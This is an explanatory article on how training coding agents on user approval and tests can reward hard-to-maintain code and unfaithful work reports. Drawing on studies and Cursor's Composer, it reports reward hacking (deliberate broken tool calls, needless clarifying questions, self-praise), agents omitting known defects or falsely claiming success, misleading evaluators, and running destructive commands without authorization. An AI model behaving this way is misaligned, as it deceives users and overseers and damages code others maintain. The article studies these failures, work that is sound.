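# User approval versus long-term maintainability in coding agents, and the pressure on agents' self-assessment

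## What do approval, maintainability and self-assessment mean for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to carry out a software task. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The person who sets the task usually decides within minutes whether to accept the result, while the people who later correct and extend the code learn over months or years how hard it is to maintain. Developers train these models partly on what people prefer and partly on what passes automated tests. This raises the worry that training favours code that users approve on delivery but that is hard to maintain, and that it encourages agents to overstate the quality of their work.

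That worry contains three claims that people often merge: that agent code is harder to maintain, that agents misreport their work, and that training on approval causes either problem. One can be true without the others. For example, an agent may write clumsy code because it lacks skill, not because a reward encouraged it, and an agent may report falsely on a well-built change.

### An ordinary session

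Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to give members 10 percent off, both in the basket and on the invoice. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines this request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text called the prompt. The model and the harness then work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex. The model responds to the prompt with either a tool call, such as a command to print a file, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can take hundreds of these rounds.

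In the shop's case, the agent would search for the files where the program computes prices, read them, and edit them. It would then run the tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes similar steps for a request to fix failing tests, except that the agent starts by running the tests to see which fail.

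The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes to the user. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the agent closes with "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." This message is a work report, which is the agent's account to the user of what it did, checked and achieved. The user then complains mildly that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the complaint goes into the next prompt along with the earlier conversation. The example session in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, ends instead with "LGTM", programmers' shorthand for "looks good to me".

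An approval signal is any sign that the user is content at or soon after delivery, such as an accepted edit, a thumbs-up or the absence of a complaint. Silence is the weakest of these. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and could count a breakdown only where the developer objected in the conversation. A developer who discards the output or repairs the code by hand without complaining looks much like a satisfied one in the log.

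In an ordinary session, the agent decides when the work is finished through self-assessment, its judgement of whether its work is correct, complete and sound. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and it hands back something it believes works. "Judges" and "believes" can refer simply to what the model treats as settled when it acts, for instance when it stops instead of running one more test, and need not imply an inner life.

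The user often has little besides the agent's report to judge the work by. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now hand over a task and come back to a report instead of following each step. An agent that resumes the work in a later session also depends on records of what came before, so a wrong report can mislead both the user and the agent.

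### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many attempts, this strengthens whatever behaviour tends to earn reward, including behaviour the designers did not intend. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Yang and colleagues cite a case from SALMON, a project that trained a chat assistant. The assistant began adding evaluations that called its own answers helpful or perfect, and the developers responded with a principle against judging its own performance.

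Tang and colleagues distinguish two main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. The other source is a result that a program can check. For code, this usually means a test-based reward, which the model earns when its code passes automated tests. Designers often score the code with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see and so cannot simply tailor its code to.

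Human preference and tests are both proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for the actual goal, and neither measures maintainability directly. Someone comparing two patches may well read the code and mark down a mess, so human preference can reflect quality, but that person is guessing how hard the code will be to maintain later. Tests establish what the code does today on the inputs the test writers thought of, which Wang and colleagues consider "only a narrow notion of functional correctness".

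### Two patches that pass the same tests

Maintainability is how easily people or agents can later understand, correct and extend code without breaking what already works. The international standard on software quality, quoted by the software-architecture project arc42, describes it as a product's capability to be "modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". The reference page *Maintainability* lists five parts: modularity, reusability, analysability (how well one can assess what an intended change will affect), modifiability and testability. Kazman and colleagues, whom arc42 also quotes, measure maintainability by the work that changes require, which they say may depend on who does it and how skilled they are. Code that is easy for another agent to maintain may therefore be hard for a person to maintain.

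Here are two ways the agent could have carried out the shop's request. Prices are in cents.

```python
# Patch A
def member_price(price):
    return price * 90 // 100

def basket_line(price, is_member):
    return member_price(price) if is_member else price

def invoice_line(price, is_member):
    return member_price(price) if is_member else price
```

```python
# Patch B
def basket_line(price, is_member):
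    return price * 90 // 100 if is_member else price

def invoice_line(price, is_member):
    return price * 9 // 10 if is_member else price
```

The patches give identical results for every price. Both pass tests that expect a member to pay 900 cents for a 1,000-cent item, in the basket and on the invoice. Patch B is shorter, so a user skimming the change might prefer it.

Six months later the shop raises the discount to 15 percent. With Patch A, a developer changes one number, which updates both the basket and the invoice. The old invoice test then fails because it still expects 900, so the developer knows to update it. With Patch B, a developer who searches for "90" finds the basket code but misses the invoice code. The basket now charges 850 cents and the invoice 900. If the developer updates only the basket's test, every test passes, and the mismatch may go unnoticed until a customer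 sees it.

This is code debt, the later cost of how code is written even though it passes its current tests. The metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham, who in a 1992 report (excerpted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*) compared shipping first-time code to borrowing. He wrote that a little debt speeds development if a prompt rewrite repays it, and that time spent on "not-quite-right code" is the interest. The shop is a toy case, but *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair with the same structure from experiments. A human version and an agent version of the same functionality both pass the tests. When an agent makes the next change to each, only the change to the human version works.

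Later trouble can also arise simply because an earlier change was wrong. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates code debt from inherited test failures, which are tests of earlier behaviour that already fail in the code from which the next task starts. In one case, an agent's first change splits some input into lines incorrectly and fails hidden tests. On the next task, the agent reuses its faulty logic and fails again, although it solves that task when it starts from the developers' version of the first change. Better-written code addresses code debt, but someone has to catch inherited failures before the next task begins.

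Own-history evaluation tests an agent on code that contains its own earlier changes instead of the developers' changes. Only this kind of evaluation can reveal either problem in the agent's later work, because a benchmark that starts every task from the developers' code discards the agent's earlier changes each time.

### Rules that protect people outside the session

Some of what a project needs from an agent does not show in the code. This includes process discipline, which means following the project's rules on how work is done, such as staying in scope, running tests and waiting for review. Teams often write these rules into a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code.

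Tang and colleagues give examples of agents ignoring such limits. Some marked tasks as done without the explicit approval the developer had asked for. One turned a minimal database change, allowing empty values in a single column, into a full migration workflow. In the more severe cases, agents ran destructive commands without authorization, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk.

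Many rules of this sort serve people other than the user. Review by a colleague makes the user wait, but it protects whoever changes the code next. Keeping to the agreed scope spares the reviewer a long, tangled change, and a full test run protects parts of the program that another team may own. The introduction to ISO/IEC's quality standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), includes as stakeholders the people who develop and acquire a product, the customers of businesses that use it, and the public. None of them can rate the agent's work in the session, and the user may well be more pleased if the agent skips the review and delivers an hour sooner.

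That does not hold for every rule. Some rules are the user's own preferences, such as a request that the agent stop asking for confirmation. Users complain immediately when the agent breaks these, so approval can teach it to respect them. Some breaches also have causes other than a pull towards pleasing the user. Anthropic warns that when a long session fills the model's working memory and the harness condenses the conversation, detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost.

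### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is made a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, formulated it in *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, credits the paper with the first reference to the law. The paper examined why Britain's experience with monetary policy had been "troublesome and at times unhappy" after the authorities changed their approach in 1971.

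Central banks at the time could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the damage seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policy puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (as worded in Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*). The best-known version is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

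Steele uses wedding rings to explain the mechanism. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, we can suppose, births about a year later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

Passing tests and satisfied users may both be informative about code, as long as nobody is training a model to produce them. A careful programmer tends to get both as a result of taking care. A model can learn other ways to get them during training, and the formal account of how a proxy separates from its goal describes this precisely. Goodhart's law is weaker than its name suggests. Goodhart meant it as a humorous aside based on limited observation, according to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The law doesn't specify how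 quickly a measure becomes unreliable, and citing it is not evidence that any particular coding agent has gone wrong.

### Value, approval and the agent's own verdict

The long-run value of a coding agent's work is what the change is worth over the life of the code, minus the cost of later corrections and the harm to anyone it affects. Nobody can measure this at delivery. Approval is the user's reaction at or soon after delivery, and it is easy to record. Self-assessment is the agent's judgment of the work before the user sees anything.

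How well approval reflects value depends largely on what the user can check. Wang and colleagues treat the user's verdict as a judgement that may be wrong, and define verifiability as its expected agreement with the correct verdict. If agreement means simple accuracy, a user who is right about 70 deliveries in 100 scores 0.7. Even a perfect score would not show the code's long-term value if the user judged only whether it works now.

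Patch B shows how approval, maintainability and self-assessment can diverge even when nobody is at fault. The tests pass, the user thanks the agent, and the agent rightly judges its work correct and complete. The agent may also judge the work sound, which is doubtful because the discount rate appears in two places, in a different form in each. Approval and self-assessment are both higher than the patch's value warrants.

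The work report can introduce another error, because an agent may report a different verdict from the one it reached. Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful reporting" for an agent's false or unsupported claims about its own actions and results, and found at least one such claim in 37 percent of the reports they sampled. Faithful reporting is separate from the quality of the work, since an agent can accurately describe a task it left unfinished or misdescribe one it completed well.

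An unfaithful claim may be an honest mistake. In one session from the study, a user reported that a server could not find its database tables. The agent added calls to create them and stated that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. It re-examined its routine only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the routine threw away every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The agent had really made the edit and seems not to have known that it did nothing, so the episode reads as a misjudgement.

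An agent might instead run the tests, see that two fail, and report that everything passes. Its self-assessment is accurate, but its report is more favourable than that assessment. To the user, this report and the one in the database case may look exactly alike, but the problems need different remedies. Better checking would have helped in the database case, where a single restart of the server exposed the fault. It would not help an agent that already knows about the failures and doesn't report them. In that case, the remedy is to change whatever rewards the favourable report.

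When an agent's report is false, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the agent misjudged its work or judged it correctly and misreported it. Session records show which outputs the agent received before it wrote the report, and a claim that contradicts one of those outputs is more suspicious than a claim about something the agent never checked. But a model can misread an output in its prompt. A false report establishes that the user received wrong information, but showing that the agent had judged its work correctly takes further evidence.

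## Why could training on approval make code worse to maintain?

A reward based on the shop developer's reaction to Patch B would have reached the model months before the mismatched discounts surfaced. The developer reacts to what they see at delivery, which is usually the working feature, the agent's report and perhaps part of the diff (the line-by-line list of changes). Someone else often has to deal with the problems that appear later.

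Training on approval makes code harder to maintain when the less maintainable patch is more likely to please users at delivery. Collecting approval before maintenance problems appear is not enough to cause this, because well-built patches also work, and users like patches that work.

### A quick patch and a careful one

In an invented example, an agent can write either a quick patch or a careful one. The quick patch saves the team 2 hours now but adds 3 hours of work later. The careful patch also saves 2 hours now but adds only 1 later. The quick patch has a defect that the agent knows about and can either disclose in its work report or leave out. Users accept the quick patch 90 percent of the time if the report omits the defect and 70 percent if the report discloses it. They accept the careful patch 80 percent of the time, perhaps because there is more code to read. A rejected patch neither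 saves nor adds any time.

| What the agent delivers | Net hours if accepted | Acceptance | Expected hours | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch, defect unmentioned | −1 | 0.90 | −0.9 | 33% | 67% |
| Careful patch | +1 | 0.80 | +0.8 | 33% | 24% |
| Quick patch, defect disclosed | −1 | 0.70 | −0.7 | 33% | 9% |

The last column comes from a common idealisation of reinforcement learning, also used in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Each option's starting probability is multiplied by exp(approval/0.1), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. This gives the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the original model. The 0.1 sets how strongly training favours approval, and a smaller number would favour it more. Here the three multipliers are in the ratio 7.39 to 2.72 to 1.

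Mean approval rises from 0.80 to 0.86, while mean value falls from −0.27 to −0.47 hours per task. Anyone who tracked only the acceptance rate would conclude that the agent had improved.

If the agent always has to disclose the defect, the top row is removed, and the careful patch, at 0.80, beats the quick one, at 0.70. Starting from an even split, the same training raises the careful patch's share to 73 percent and the mean value from +0.05 to +0.40 hours. The patches, the users' tastes and the training pressure haven't changed, so whether training on approval helps or harms the code depends on whether the agent can stay silent about the defect in its work report.

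### When approval and value come apart

Shapira and colleagues derived the condition under which training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any measurable property of a response. Training raises the average of a property exactly when the property has a positive covariance with the exponential weight among the responses the model gave before training. When training pressure is light, the condition is simply that responses that earn more reward also tend to have more of the property.

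In the example, the covariance between approval and expected hours is slightly negative, about −0.007, so value falls from the start. If users accept the undisclosed quick patch 85 percent of the time instead of 90, light training (dividing by 0.5 instead of 0.1) raises mean value slightly, from −0.25 to −0.24 hours, but harder training (dividing by 0.1) lowers it to −0.28. This happens because light training mostly reduces use of the disclosed quick patch, which is both unpopular and harmful, while harder training concentrates on the option users like most, which is still the undisclosed quick patch.

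Training at this pressure does little harm to a model that already has good habits. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no property, the shift shrinks as the original model approaches always or never showing it. For example, if an agent starts out writing the careful patch 98 percent of the time and each of the two alternatives 1 percent of the time, the same training would raise its share of undisclosed quick patches from 1 percent to under 3 percent.

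In one experiment, public reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user held a false belief. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring of several answers then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. None of the questions involved code, so the 30 to 40 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for agents' reports on their work. But the experiment shows that a single reward can improve behaviour on some prompts and worsen it on others.

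### Errors in the reward model

Reward models add their own error because they learn from a limited number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using a fixed "gold" model in place of human raters, so they could compare the learned score with the score it was meant to predict. As training moved the model being trained away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

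*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the curve as R = d(a − b log d). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's responses have drifted from the original's, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and its data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), after which further training lowers R. The same formula fitted methods that train directly on preferences, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

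More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Over this range, a 500-fold increase in data raises the square-root term by only about 40 percent. They also derive how far to train. The permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

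All of this research measures how well a learned reward matches the raters' preferences. The patch example shows a different problem, because value falls even though the example uses the users' true acceptance rates. With more comparisons, a reward model would learn more precisely that users prefer the quick patch with the unmentioned defect. A coding agent trained on approval can have both problems, and collecting more ratings only helps the reward model match the raters more closely.

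### An older version of the problem

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a production worker makes goods and looks after the machine. Paying per item encourages output but can lead the worker to neglect or abuse the machine. In another, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores stops encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drills what the exam covers.

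The model makes this exact. The worker divides effort between a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2. Let B₁ and B₂ be what a little more effort on each is worth to the employer. Let C₁₂ be how much effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and C₂₂ how quickly additional effort on task 2 becomes more costly in its own right. If the employer can measure task 1 perfectly, the best pay rate for it is

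B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

The employer pays less for task 1 than it is worth because extra effort on it takes effort away from task 2. In the model of a home-renovation contractor, attention to one part of the job reduces attention to another, and the unmeasured part is essential, so the best contract has no performance pay. A fixed wage works because people will do some work without an incentive and will divide it as the employer asks.

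A coding agent is like an employee using an employer's machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best contract depends on who owns the machine. A contractor who owns it bears the wear, so the customer can safely pay for output. If the employer owns it, output incentives should be weak because the employee doesn't bear the wear. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. The codebase belongs to the team, and its later condition doesn't affect the agent's training unless someone builds it into the reward. A model in reinforcement learning has no fixed wage, but the nearest equivalent would be light training pressure, which leaves more of the habits the model had already learned from code.

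Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and its behaviour depends partly on the designers' real aims and partly on the evaluation. Qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover get no more effort than they would under ideal priorities, and typically less. The proof doesn't depend on the training method, but it assumes that effort spent on one quality doesn't improve another.

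That assumption is doubtful for code. An agent that spends hundreds of rounds on one large change has to build on its own earlier edits, so a clear structure may help it pass the final tests. This would make C₁₂ negative in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, and rewarding the measured task would then also encourage the unmeasured one. An agent writing a ten-line patch gets no such benefit, because it finishes before the code's structure matters. The theory therefore predicts more neglect of structure when the agent's task ends early and the code stays in use.

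### The evidence from experiments

The best-known experiment that tests this mechanism on code is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition-style programming problems, which had an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people judged a program mostly by trying two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

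Ten students with Python experience then had 10 minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Training raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6 percent of the original model's programs and 47.9 percent of the trained model's. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the higher approval wasn't due to less effort.

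The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which make code harder to maintain. In one pair of incorrect programs, the original model had put its logic in a small function where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model had used nested loops with no helper function. Its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on simple tests, which the trained model had learned to pass.

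Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll raised serious doubts about the study in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after inspecting its code and rerunning part of it. In the study's other task, answering questions about a long story, the software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. After Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw reward hacking.

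The critics did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, but they found that the setup cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A tight limit favours dense code, so it could explain the missing helper functions even if training created no pressure to fool people. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics add that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that truncation is common in practice and that real judges also lack time to check everything. The programming result is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but the size of the effect is unreliable, and the result does not cover work reports because the evaluators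 judged only programs.

The critics distinguish paid annotators, whom the study imitated, from ordinary users. They accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests with a small group of users had looked good, and OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said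 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-based reward contributed.

*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study, is more directly relevant to how agents report on their work. It compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, more than 80 percent of the model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, a much higher share than before. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and paltered more often, meaning it misled people with true statements. A coding agent that leaves a known defect out of an otherwise accurate report is paltering. However, the study tested a chat assistant, so it doesn't show how often coding agents do this.

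### Where the argument weakens

The patch example depends on users missing the defect. Suppose some users read the diff closely, and those who spot the defect react just like users who were told about it. Acceptance of the undisclosed quick patch then falls from 0.90 towards 0.70 as more users spot the defect, and the careful patch earns more approval once they find it in more than half of all deliveries. The careful patch could also earn more approval if users who value clean design accepted it more than 90 percent of the time. Later evidence on code review addresses how well developers judge such things.

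Even if most users read code closely, that may not protect the rest. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. A coding agent could similarly learn to disclose defects only to people who ask pointed questions about the diff. No experiment discussed here has shown this with code, and real users are harder to sort than simulated ones. But measuring only how often users read closely on average could miss such a pattern.

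Users who return to the same code deal with the later problems themselves. They have reason to look harder before they accept a change, and after one misleading report they may trust the next one less. This considerably weakens the argument for people who maintain their own projects. It helps training less than one might expect, because these users complain in a later session. Ordinary feedback then lowers the reward for the agent's work in that later session, even if that work was a good repair. The original patch keeps its approval unless the model's developers trace the problem back to it, as some proposals for rewards based on later outcomes would have them do.

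### Tests leave the same gap

Rewarding the agent only for passing tests, with no user approval involved, would not distinguish between the shop's two patches, because both would earn the full reward. In the example with three options, if every option passes the tests, the weights are equal and the mean value stays at −0.27 hours.

That is better than −0.47. A test-based reward doesn't depend on the work report, so the agent gains nothing by hiding a defect or by disclosing one. The problem returns if a quick patch is more likely to pass than a careful redesign, for instance because the redesign changes more code and sometimes breaks an old test. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment was a case of this kind. The reward during training came from two simple tests, and people were involved only afterwards.

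*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends using tests as the main reward wherever they are available. It recommends human or model preferences only for secondary goals, and preferably only when the code works. This is sensible protection against code that merely looks good, but it rewards maintainability only to the extent that the secondary reward captures it.

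An agent can also deliver less than the task requires when there is no user to please. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu, who has trained and evaluated large coding agents, describes agents that judge their work only by the checks they expect to face. Such an agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, passes them and declares the task finished. Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent exploits no loophole, such as rewriting the official tests or copying in the expected answers. One of Fu's examples, from research at Google DeepMind, is an agent that tests only whether its function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. Fu gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use and considers the cause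 still unclear.

Adding a score for code quality might not fix this, because the score is another proxy. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a project in which a reward for quality alone led the model to produce empty code or only comments, since an empty file contains no bad code. Another project, PurpCode, had the same problem with security when its models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure'".

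## What happens when a coding product trains on its users' reactions?

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded their model for passing two simple tests. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has plenty of feedback because its customers constantly accept, reject, rewrite and complain about code. The company has explained how it trains models on those reactions. Cursor has since become part of SpaceX. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product is now called Grok Build but keeps its agent harness. The company ran the training experiments under the old name.

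### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab is an autocomplete model that predicts a developer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

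Wrong suggestions distract people, so Cursor wanted to show fewer of them. One option was a second model that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides weak suggestions, which GitHub Copilot was doing in 2022 with what seems to have been a 15 percent cutoff. Cursor trained Tab itself instead. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

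0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method, a form of reinforcement learning called policy gradient, needs data from the current version of the model (on-policy data). Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step, which took 1.5 to 2 hours when the company wrote about it.

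The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over a similar amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that developers would have rejected. This is useful in autocomplete, where a developer who sees no suggestion keeps typing.

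### A new agent every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar approach for Composer, Cursor's own agent model, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can copy a user's computer quite well but not the person using it, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions.

In each training round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model and converts their responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cursor runs the updated model on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. A round takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in one day.

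Cursor reports results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users given different versions. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and they waited 10.3 percent less time for a response. The company gives no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

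Cursor trained the model on users' responses and then judged it largely by users' responses, a limitation that better statistics would not remove. The results suggest that training produced what it rewarded, along with a faster agent, but they are weak evidence about any quality that users' responses don't reflect.

Cursor has not published the formula that turns a reaction into a reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness, and the reward may resemble them. The first is the Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply to the agent's work and judges whether the user was satisfied. A user who pastes in an error trace counts as dissatisfied, and one who moves on to other work without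 complaint counts as satisfied.

ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's team lists other possible signals, including whether users switch models or stop using the product. The team was wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because only some users bother to give them. Edits and departures cover all users but are more open to interpretation.

### Avoiding the penalty without doing the work

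Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so those tasks never produced a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30 percent chance of success. A real attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0 because Cursor throws the example away.

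Training never rewarded the habit, which probably grew because each failed attempt made further attempts less likely. The probabilities of all the agent's options must add up to one, so broken calls became more likely as real attempts became less so. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, a real attempt is the better choice again.

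The second problem involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, since code it hadn't written couldn't earn a penalty. Here is an illustrative scale, not Cursor's actual one: an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1, and no edit 0. With an acceptance probability of p, editing earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

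This is negative whenever p is below one half. If p is 40 percent, editing earns −0.2 and asking earns 0, so the agent does better by asking even if the request was clear.

The structure is the same as in the Tab example, except that the threshold is 50 percent instead of 25. Cursor wanted Tab to do nothing when it was uncertain, but a person who asks an agent for a change wants it made, and a needless question only delays it.

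On the illustrative scale, the agent would still edit whenever acceptance was more likely than not. But Cursor's real reward had a quirk that kept the incentive to avoid editing from ever reversing. The company says that editing rates "decrease precipitously" without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise editing rates, but doesn't describe the change.

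One possible correction is to penalize questions. A penalty of 0.2 on the illustrative scale would lower the threshold for editing from 50 to 40 percent. A penalty of 1 would make editing the better choice at any chance of success above zero. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a prompt is unclear, so the penalty can also be too high. The right value depends on how much harm a wrong edit does, which can't be measured from users' immediate reactions if the mistake surfaces months later.

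Both hacks also bear on self-assessment. Composer needed some internal signal of how likely it was to succeed in order to make broken calls mainly on tasks it would fail, or to ask questions mainly when an edit was risky. This signal may have been just a learned association between certain kinds of request and bad outcomes, but it would still have been useful to the user, for example as a warning that the edit might not work. Training instead rewarded Composer for using it to avoid penalties.

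Jackson and colleagues mention another hack: a model can split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. They don't say whether Composer did this. One common complexity metric counts the decision points in each function and adds one. A function with nine decisions scores 10, but if it is split into three functions with three decisions each, each scores only 4. Someone reading the code still has to follow nine decisions, and now has to jump between functions. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's incorrect programs had too few helper functions, so a reward that simply favoured more helper functions, or fewer, could make code worse.

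### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere from data collection to the reward calculation. But they argue that hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and react when it doesn't work, so Cursor can treat each attempted hack as a bug report.

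In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between simulation and real use. Real users also make requests that a simulation's designers would not think of.

Yet the two hacks are poor examples of users catching a cheat. A user who ran into a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. In the other case, Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching the problem. That Cursor found and fixed both problems counts in favour of its process, but it doesn't show that users' reactions would have corrected them.

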